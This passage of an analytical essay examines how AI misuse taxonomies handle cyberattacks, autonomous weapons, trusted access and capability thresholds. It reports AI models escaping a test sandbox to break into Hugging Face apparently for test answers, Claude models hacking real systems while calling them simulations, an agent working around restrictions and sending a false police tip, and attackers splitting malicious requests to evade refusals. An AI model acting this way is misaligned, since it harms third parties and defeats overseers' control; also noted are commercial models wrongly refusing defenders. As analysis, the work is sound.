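Past cyberattacks have been much less alarming. Ukrainian engineers restored power within about six hours after a cyberattack, largely by operating equipment manually. A security researcher found a way to halt WannaCry's spread on the day it began. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate excludes patients not covered by Medicare, a public insurance program mainly for older Americans, but the number is still far from mass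 killing.

However, the same objection would exclude biological weapons. The 36 biological attacks in the terrorism database killed about nine people in total, an average of 0.25 per attack. Biological weapons belong in a mass-harm class because of what a pathogen could do, so consistency requires judging cyber by its potential too.

Accidents provide some evidence of how much harm a cyberattack could do. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, including some in hospitals, but most organisations recovered within days. During the Texas winter storm of 2021, millions of homes lost power and the state counted 246 deaths, many of them from cold. A cyberattack that caused a similar power cut could therefore kill hundreds of people. Pandemics have shown that disease can kill millions, but no comparable event has shown that a cyberattack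 could.

AI could make past attacks and accidents a poor guide to future ones by changing their scale. A shortage of skilled intruders used to limit how many targets a group could attack at once, but the individual criminals in Anthropic's misuse report each attacked several victims with AI's help. AI's cyber abilities also spread quickly. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

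Scale can also make each attack more harmful. A hospital whose computers fail can send patients to another hospital nearby, but not if computers fail at every hospital in the region on the same day. Ten simultaneous attacks could therefore kill many more people than ten attacks spread over a year.

AI will probably multiply common attacks most easily, and most criminals who carry these out want money. Shutting down a region's power for weeks requires a different motive and, even with AI's help, research into the particular equipment involved. The claim about scale is plausible for a small group of attacks, but it is a weak reason to put every kind of cyber misuse in the same class as pandemics.

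A better rule would decide whether to include a cyberattack based on how many people it could deprive of power, water or medical care, and for how long. Investigators could apply this rule after an attack, and planners could apply it to a threat model, which describes who might cause which harm and how. It would be much less useful for judging a single request for an exploit, because the target is usually unknown.

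## Why lethal autonomous weapons fit misuse categories badly

AI can help a person make or use a weapon, for example by writing malware or planning a biological attack, but in an autonomous weapon the AI is part of the weapon. For example, a drone loaded with explosives might circle over a road until its software classifies a vehicle below as a tank, and then dive at it. The soldier who launched the drone did not choose that vehicle and may never learn which one it hit.

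The usual ways of studying and preventing misuse don't help much with lethal autonomous weapons. An uplift study is unnecessary when an army has bought software specifically to help with targeting. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse requests for malware, but an army would reject a drone that refused to attack tanks. A company also has no reason to search its records for suspicious customers when the customer is a defence ministry whose contract states what it wants.

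AI can also contribute earlier, when an engineer asks a chatbot to help write the drone's targeting code. Helping to make a weapon in this way resembles the other kinds of misuse. The weapons entry in the MIT repository covers both cases.

### Who chooses the target

Risk lists usually have in mind a machine that hunts people. The legal and military definitions are wider, and they differ from one another.

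The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons broadly. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack people or objects "without further human intervention" (ICRC, 2026). Such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, so the user cannot know in advance exactly who or what it will hit, or when.

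The US Department of Defense uses almost the same words in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the current definition, which explicitly includes weapons that their operators can stop. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 edition dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this matters less than it might seem because the directive still defines an operator as a person.

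The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it sends most proposals for autonomous weapons through a demanding review by senior officials. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* both point out that it neither bans such weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though people often assume that it does.

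A group of government experts agreed on the third definition in September 2026, after more than a decade of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening.

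Unlike the other two, this definition mentions death. States had argued for ten years about whether to keep the word "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. According to a United Nations transcript of the September session, the chair understood the compromise to mean that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. An army therefore cannot avoid the definition by saying that it built a drone to destroy empty vehicles.

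The chair also explained that the drone is an autonomous weapon if soldiers tell it to attack tanks and it selects which ones, but may not be if the soldiers have picked out a particular column of tanks themselves.

It is less clear which components count as part of the weapon system. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated", but the final text requires only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and a distant launcher may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. A radar or an analysis program that is not itself a weapon might then count as part of one, and might need a legal review.

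### What "malicious" takes for granted

Blauth and colleagues list autonomous weapons as a type of malicious use, and many other taxonomies do something similar. The objection to this has four steps:

1. A use of AI is malicious only if the user intends wrongful harm.
2. The typical user of an autonomous weapon is a state's armed forces, acting openly and claiming to obey the law.
3. States disagree about whether such use is wrong, and under what conditions.
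4. So anyone who files autonomous weapons under malicious use has taken a side in that disagreement.

Someone could reject the first step because the definition in Brundage and colleagues requires only an intent to compromise somebody's security, justified or not. But every army that fires at an enemy has that intent. On this reading, using a missile battery to defend a city against bombers is malicious use, and the label no longer helps anyone decide what to prevent.

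A more practical reply to the second step is that states will not be the only users. Small drones are cheap, and software that recognises people or vehicles is easy to obtain. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC warns that armed groups may acquire or modify autonomous weapons that target people, and that criminals and terrorists may use them. "Malicious use" accurately describes a case in which a gang sends such a drone after a judge.

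But the reply would be equally right if the gang used a rifle. The gang's purpose makes the attack malicious, and the drone's autonomy makes it easier to carry out or harder to trace. The reply therefore justifies one entry for criminal and terrorist use of autonomous weapons and another for states that use them against civilians, but not an entry for the weapons themselves.

The diplomats in Geneva have been more careful than the taxonomists about the third step. France insisted on a broad definition, and several delegations stressed that a system is not prohibited just because it meets the definition. A separate part of the text prohibits certain weapons, including those that cannot be used lawfully at all and those whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

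A category based on bad intent also misses much of what worries the ICRC. An army might borrow a civilian bus to move troops. The bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, so an enemy commander may launch a drone programmed with its description. By the time the drone finds it, the bus may be carrying civilians on its normal route again. If the drone strikes, it kills people nobody intended to kill, even though the software recognised the bus correctly. In the scheme of Bengio and colleagues, this is closer to an accident than to misuse, although "malfunction" is a poor name for it because nothing broke.

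Slattery and colleagues justify the misuse label by pointing to deliberate human decisions. The bus case also weakens that justification, because nobody decided on these deaths, even though somebody decided to launch the drone.

### Where the category appears and disappears

Surveys of risk discuss autonomous weapons much more than the documents that bind companies do. The MIT repository includes them, but chapter 8 of Gabriel et al. (2024) does not.

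Companies' usage policies mostly deal with weapons in general. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids the development, procurement or use of weapons, including conventional ones. A hobbyist who asks for help arming a drone therefore breaks the rules whether or not the drone picks its own targets. Such policies have become more permissive of military use. OpenAI removed a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Governments can also negotiate their own terms.

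Safety frameworks generally have no threshold for autonomous weapons. The 2025 versions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set thresholds for cyber and biological abilities, but not for these weapons. One reason is that a threshold has to measure something a model can do, and the abilities involved are ordinary. A model that can tell a tank from a tractor in a photograph becomes dangerous only when someone connects it to a warhead. The frameworks also mainly cover what outsiders might do with a released model, and are not designed for judging a sale to the developer's own government.

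The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The exclusion depends on purpose, so the Act applies if a police force takes over software that an army developed. Such a transfer is plausible, as the ICRC expects that weapons designed to target people could spread from war to law enforcement.

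The documents that have consequences omit lethal autonomous weapons for different reasons. Developers' frameworks leave them out because the category does not describe a measurable ability of a model, while the EU defers to international law, where states have not agreed on specific rules.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

That left contracts, and in early 2026 the main American argument over autonomous weapons was about one. The military used Anthropic's Claude models under an agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to keep its limits against using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

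Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because it is incompatible with democratic values. His objection to autonomous weapons was instead that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the department on improving reliability.

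In risk taxonomy terms, Anthropic treated surveillance as misuse and autonomous weapons as a likely malfunction. It was prepared to lose a large customer over these weapons, but it did not describe them as malicious.

The department replied that it had no interest in either practice, and that a supplier should not decide how the military carries out lawful operations. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might control. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law,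 while it considered that case.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. The published terms bar the military from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so this restriction is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI argued that supplying the models only through the cloud adds a technical safeguard, because a fully autonomous weapon would need to run them on board.

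The dispute also shows why definitions matter in a contract. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. A supplier that bans "fully autonomous" weapons may still permit a drone that chooses its own target while an operator watches and has a few seconds to object, even though that drone counts as autonomous under the directive.

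### The talks in Geneva and Shenzhen

The experts' definition was part of a longer set of "elements" for a future agreement, which they adopted by consensus in September. The ICRC considered a draft from July good enough to start negotiating a treaty, but it wanted two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The other would have limited the weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and so would have protected the bus.

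States agreed on less than the word "consensus" suggests. Türkiye put on record that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control over a weapon, and that the text should not serve as a step towards a binding treaty.

The convention's members met for a review conference in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

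*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from a treaty supporter's viewpoint. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of these terms, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

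The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more equivocal, describing a glass "half full or half empty", as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Activists told the same reporter that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, but not on a large scale.

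Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. China, in its own account, said more generally that AI should stay "always under human control".

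Even a written version might change little, because a soldier who tells a drone to look for tanks and then launches it has been involved in the decision, yet the drone would still count as autonomous under all three definitions.

### Programs that pick their own targets

Some software also selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Stuxnet searched for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment and sabotaged it without further instructions. The AI agent in Sysdig's ransomware case moved through a network and destroyed data by itself. If autonomy defines the category, these programs arguably belong in it.

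The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems for operations in cyberspace. The Geneva talks have also concentrated on physical weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a field manual prepared for the delegates, with scenarios in the air, on land and at sea.

However, the September definition does not explicitly exclude code. A program instructed to cause as much disruption as possible in an enemy region could break into a hospital's power controls and shut them down, and patients could die. It would have identified, selected and engaged a target in a way that results in loss of life. But the definition does not settle whether code can be a "weapon" or whether deaths that follow from a power failure count, so it is unclear whether the program meets it.

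The ICRC's main concern about autonomous weapons, that their users don't choose the specific targets, applies to self-spreading code at least as strongly as to drones. A drone has a limited range and one warhead, whereas self-spreading code can reach computers its developers didn't know about, as NotPetya did.

Even so, most hacking agents fit better in the cyber category. Developers can test them on an isolated network, and defenders can stop them as they would a human intruder, by fixing the flaws they use or cutting off their access. None of these methods works on a drone that recognises tanks. Many users of hacking agents are criminals, so calling that use malicious is uncontroversial. A taxonomy can record autonomy as a separate property, as Chin does with the entity that causes a risk, instead of moving an attack to another category when it runs without a human operator.

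The program in the hospital is an exception if an army launched it. Its effects are those of a weapon in war, and the commander who released it should have to say whether the likely victims could be foreseen and the damage limited, just as a commander who launches a drone should. Such a program belongs under both cyber and autonomous weapons, because engineers have to stop it and lawyers have to judge its use.

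## Defenders, attackers and AI agents acting on their own

Someone who looks for a way into a company's network may intend to report the flaw or to exploit it, and some people do both. One extortionist in Anthropic's misuse report claimed to have earned bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. The search for flaws was presumably much the same in both roles.

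Misuse depends on the user's intent, which skilled operators leave out of their requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building surveillance malware. Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently once the operator split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development. In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play thousands of fake people on dating apps, with instructions that read like those for a role-playing app. This was fraud because the victims believed they were talking to real people, but no single conversation revealed that they believed this.

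Sometimes even the user does not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If chatbots had existed, these scientists could have described their intentions honestly when asking for help and still have been helping to build a weapon.

A filter that looks for stated malice therefore catches mainly careless people. Companies have to look at other signals.

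### Identity, authorisation and patterns of use

Identity is the easiest of these signals to check, but it is weak evidence of intent. Two members of a Chinese espionage group in Anthropic's report were computing undergraduates, and one had been an intern at a security company, so their credentials looked like those of trainee defenders.

Authorisation, meaning the target's owner has agreed to the test, is more informative. It separates a penetration test from a break-in, and in principle someone can confirm it with the owner, but a model usually has only the user's word for it. Authorisation also doesn't help when there is no target yet. The same espionage group looked for flaws in security products on its own laboratory copies, as an honest researcher would, while also attacking organisations without authorisation.

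The scale and pattern of use can reveal misuse that isn't apparent from a single request. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that technical skill no longer separated high-risk users from low-risk ones. The two groups differed in orchestration, meaning how far they had organised AI into a coordinated operation. One criminal used software to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and similar secrets that programmers had left in the code. A researcher might run the same search, but would not then use the passwords to steal customers' data.

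A provider can only see such patterns if it keeps records. Some customers have agreements that stop the provider from retaining their data. These agreements protect trade secrets and patients' privacy, but one platform in Anthropic's report used a no-retention service to hide the content of its biology requests.

### Describing the attacker before the test

Developers also need to define the attacker they have in mind when they test a model, before there are any users to check, but their definitions are often vague. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That phrase could describe a program with ten people working for a year or one with a thousand people working for ten years.

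Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that evaluators specify six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has several tiers, which draw on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Medical researchers similarly set their analysis plan before a trial starts, so that they can't change it to suit the results. Zhang considers specifying the attacker in advance most urgent for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

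The six attributes apply to both CBRN and cyber misuse. A lack of money and infrastructure rules out many would-be biological attackers but few cyber attackers, because an off-the-shelf model costs very little to start using, as Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*.

AI complicates the profiles, however. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid service, so the keys' owners paid for the AI. An investigator who saw only the results would probably have assumed that a well-funded team was responsible. A profile has to describe the skills and resources attackers have without the model, or it will count the model's help as their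 own ability.

Zhang's taxonomy doesn't include intent among its attributes. It sorts people already assumed to be attackers into types, which is useful for designing a test but doesn't help a company decide whether a particular customer is an attacker.

### How trusted access works

Trusted access moves that decision from the request to the customer. OpenAI's programme works roughly as follows:

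1. The user proves who they are. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, individuals go through an automated identity check, and the programme was growing to thousands of people and hundreds of teams.
2. OpenAI assigns a level of access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI describes Red as specialised for authorised work such as penetration testing and checking whether an exploit works.
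3. The user gets a model that refuses less. GPT-5.4-Cyber, for example, will analyse a finished program for malware or flaws when the user doesn't have the source code.
4. Some requests remain off limits. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, OpenAI still blocks credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems without authorisation.
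5. OpenAI monitors how people use the model and adjusts access accordingly.

Anthropic divides access by offering two versions of one underlying model, which it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is available to the general public and has strong safeguards for cyber and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which lets them use more of the model's capabilities.

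In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber ability. Most users could have it review code for security problems but not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. This division by function roughly follows the distinction between a vulnerability and an exploit. A small group of testers had full access. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI would not name the organisations. OpenAI planned to admit more people through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model helped defenders without too much potential for misuse.

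Neither arrangement would restrain someone who stole the model itself.

### Wrong refusals, unequal access and ways round the checks

AI models' safeguards sometimes block defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. To work out what had happened, its staff had to give a model large amounts of the intruder's commands and code. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers. It helped them go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

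OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which will help in future incidents. But a company cannot wait for approval during a break-in, so defenders need to apply beforehand. Even with access, they may prefer a model of their own, as Hugging Face found, because it keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive evidence in-house. OpenAI also expected Astra to wrongly refuse some requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned users about this.

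Access is also unequal. A large security company can easily prove who it is, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may struggle to. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and OpenAI's approach is to approve many defenders instead of a few. TechInformed describes a plan to include local governments and smaller operators of critical infrastructure, and OpenAI has since announced a $1 billion programme of subsidised access, training and partnerships. But OpenAI still sets the test that applicants must pass. Anthropic does not offer its models in some countries, which excludes even honest applicants there.

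Thieves can take over approved accounts. Since June 2026 OpenAI has required approved users to use phishing-resistant logins. This protects people who type a password into a fake page, but many of the thieves in Anthropic's report took API keys, which customers had often left in public code by mistake. An attack made with a stolen key also looks like the work of the key's owner. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, partly by attacking companies that work with AI developers. All the attempts failed, but they show that trusted partners are also targets.

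The hardest objection to answer is that attackers can use another model. The biology platform in Anthropic's report automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Users of open-weight models have no account to suspend, and Happe and colleagues cite research in which small models running on an ordinary user's hardware performed competitively at penetration testing. The reply is that trusted access only has to delay attackers long enough for defenders to fix the most important flaws. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind in AISI's comparison, so there is a delay, but it is short.

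Restrictions seem to influence which models people misuse. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos models. A researcher working on bird flu could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models. Part of the reason may be that the stronger models were newer and had fewer users.

### What the threat reports record

Anthropic's seven harm areas allow a rough comparison between the categories in taxonomies and the misuse that a developer has actually found:

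| Harm area | Cases described | Outcome, as far as Anthropic knows |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Six groups | Theft from many organisations, and extortion |
| Influence operations | Nine | Little or no real audience in most cases |
| Surveillance | Several | Tools for watching dissidents, diasporas and whole populations |
| Conventional weapons | Six | A rocket test that apparently failed; other work on designs, software, procurement and intelligence |
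| Biological misuse | Five | Research with possible harmful uses, but no known weapon |
| Scams and fraud | One | Fake dating profiles that talked to at least 25,000 people |
| Distillation | Campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers | Large-scale copying of Claude's abilities |

The cyber, influence and surveillance categories contain many cases. Happe and colleagues reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that attackers mostly used AI to gather information, write malware and deceive people, and that state-linked groups also ran influence campaigns. Google's 2026 description of criminals with a zero-day exploit also belongs in the cyber category.

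The report includes one clear case involving lethal autonomous weapons. A small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to build software for a swarm of explosive drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and on real circuit boards. The report has no harm area for nuclear or radiological weapons.

The five cases in the report's biological category involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. Two of the cases concerned toxins, which could equally count as chemical, and in both Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from countries where it isn't available. If misuse requires an intention to cause harm, the report may contain no cases of biological misuse.

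In one of the weapons cases, a Chinese user wanted help with a system to stop torpedoes, which navies develop openly. The work counted as misuse because Anthropic's rules prohibit weapons design and don't allow use from China, although Anthropic itself has supplied the US military. In practice, the company often enforces a rule about who may do something, without deciding whether the user is malicious.

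The numbers in the table do not measure how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic chose notable cases, which is probably why ordinary fraud has only one. Its findings also depend on what its investigators and software look for. Conventional weapons are a new category since its November 2025 report, perhaps because more people tried to build them with Claude or because Anthropic started looking for them. Anthropic usually cannot see what happens after material leaves its service, or what people do with open-weight models. It also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to distillation, because distillation helps its competitors.

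The larger sample of 832 banned accounts avoids some of this selection. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them used AI to write malware. But the sample still includes only accounts Anthropic caught, and writing malware is easier to spot than, say, asking which companies in a city use a particular brand of router.

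The small number of recorded CBRN misuse cases could mean that few people have tried, that the safeguards worked, or that the people who succeeded hid it well. The reports don't show which. They are better evidence about cyber misuse, where victims notice stolen data and investigators can often compare their evidence with the developer's.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Happe and colleagues expect AI to favour attackers in the short term. They argue that older hacking tools were always limited in some way. Metasploit, a popular collection of exploits, made attacks available to more people, but it contained a fixed set of exploits and a person chose the target. With AI agents, what the tool will do, how much damage it could cause and who will be able to use it are all hard to predict. Because all three limits weaken together, none can make up for the others.

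That argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. The same paper reports that one research tool for penetration testing became 16 to 25 times more successful with the models released around November 2025, an improvement that helps honest testers as much as thieves. OpenAI's researchers, for example, used Daybreak Red to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome.

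More than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled, to roughly 1,400 so far. The count leaves out flaws that attackers have found and kept secret. The Chinese espionage group, for example, found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month and added working exploits to a private collection.

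Large companies can keep up with some of this. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Elsewhere, finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 that the list marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The list therefore records fixes for about 4% of these flaws, although some maintainers may have fixed flaws without the list showing it.

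A fix can help attackers for a while, because they can study it to find the flaw it repairs and then attack people who have not installed it. Anthropic describes criminals who race to do this.

Most attacks don't need a new flaw, so finding thousands more won't protect a company whose employee has posted a password online. The intruders in Anthropic's report relied mainly on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment. AI made these methods faster, and some break-ins took only two or three hours.

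Attackers seem to have the advantage for now, because they can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to wait for someone to write a fix and for users to install it. The steady exploitation rate suggests that the advantage is not yet overwhelming. It is probably smallest against companies with their own security staff and largest against small organisations that update their software late.

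### Attacks that nobody ordered

When Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, it did not know who was responsible. It reported it to the police and described the intruder as an attacker using an autonomous AI system. Most taxonomies would have classified this as a cyberattack. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to carry out difficult attacks, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

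Brundage and colleagues would exclude this case because they leave out accidents. Bengio and colleagues would class it as a malfunction. In the MIT repository it would presumably move from cyberattacks and weapons to the domain for AI system failures, with an AI as the cause. But the break-in had not changed in those five days, and Hugging Face still had to close the same holes and replace the same passwords.

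Anthropic has changed how it classifies similar incidents involving its Claude models. On four occasions during security tests, the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In July, Anthropic said that three of these incidents looked closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

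The researchers reached this conclusion partly by rerunning the models from points in the original records after changing some of the evidence. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when they made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Although the two models had done similar things, Opus 4.7's main problem was that it didn't check whether it had permission.

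"Recklessness" is a useful term here because it covers conduct between an accident and a deliberate attack. A driver who speeds through a school zone doesn't intend to hit anyone, but we don't treat a collision as simple bad luck. Most risk taxonomies offer only "intentional" and "unintentional", and perhaps "other". It is debatable whether the term fits a language model, and Anthropic's evidence about what was going on inside the models is weak. But the term at least distinguishes a model that ignored signs of harm from one that had no such signs.

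Some unintended actions by AI agents don't involve hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip would have been a malicious hoax if a person had sent it, but a taxonomy of misuse has no category for a false tip that an AI sends on its own.

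Records of such incidents would be better if they separated what the agent did from what people had asked it to do. The Hugging Face case would appear under unauthorised access, where other defenders would look for it, with a note that its operators had ordered an attack on a different target. The false tip would appear under deception, with a note that nobody had asked for it.

The distinction matters less for some safeguards than for others. Anthropic built the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 to stop malicious users, but found that they would also have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. It had left such filters off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims to be in a simulation were persuasive.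 An AI's stated reasons can thus mislead a company much as a user's request can. Trusted access would not have helped, because the people running these tests were already trusted.

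## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers have to choose many safeguards before a model has users whose identity or pattern of use they could check, so at that stage they can only study what the model can do. Their safety frameworks therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer commits to particular safeguards. A threshold applies whether the danger comes from a thief who uses the model or from a model that breaks into a company on its own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

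*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations, contains an early list of nine abilities to test for. They are cyber offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's ability to identify what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (its ability to copy itself and keep running elsewhere). Cyber offence and weapons are separate entries. Several of the other abilities could make misuse or an accident worse but are not themselves kinds of misuse.

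### From a category to a commitment

A category such as "biological weapons" commits a developer to nothing until further steps connect it to a test and a safeguard. OpenAI's treatment of biology is a good example:

1. The threat model describes who could do what, and what stops them now. One of OpenAI's concerns a novice who wants to make a known pathogen, and the company suspects that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles.
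2. The threshold turns this into a level of ability. A model reaches "High" if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021.
3. Tests estimate whether the model has reached that level. OpenAI uses four sets of questions about laboratory problems and compares the model's scores with experts' scores.
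4. The safeguards depend on the result. Under its own rules, OpenAI may not release a model rated High until its protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

Because the 2021 baseline is fixed, small gains from one model to the next still add up.

Test scores alone don't determine a rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, passed the expert mark on three of the four sets. On the virology questions it scored 56%, against a mark of 31%. It passed another set, with a mark of 80%, only because OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers, since a refusal can hide an ability. This raised its score from 63% to 90%. OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution and says that laboratory trials might change the rating. OpenAI's leaders make the decision after an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews such results and makes a recommendation.

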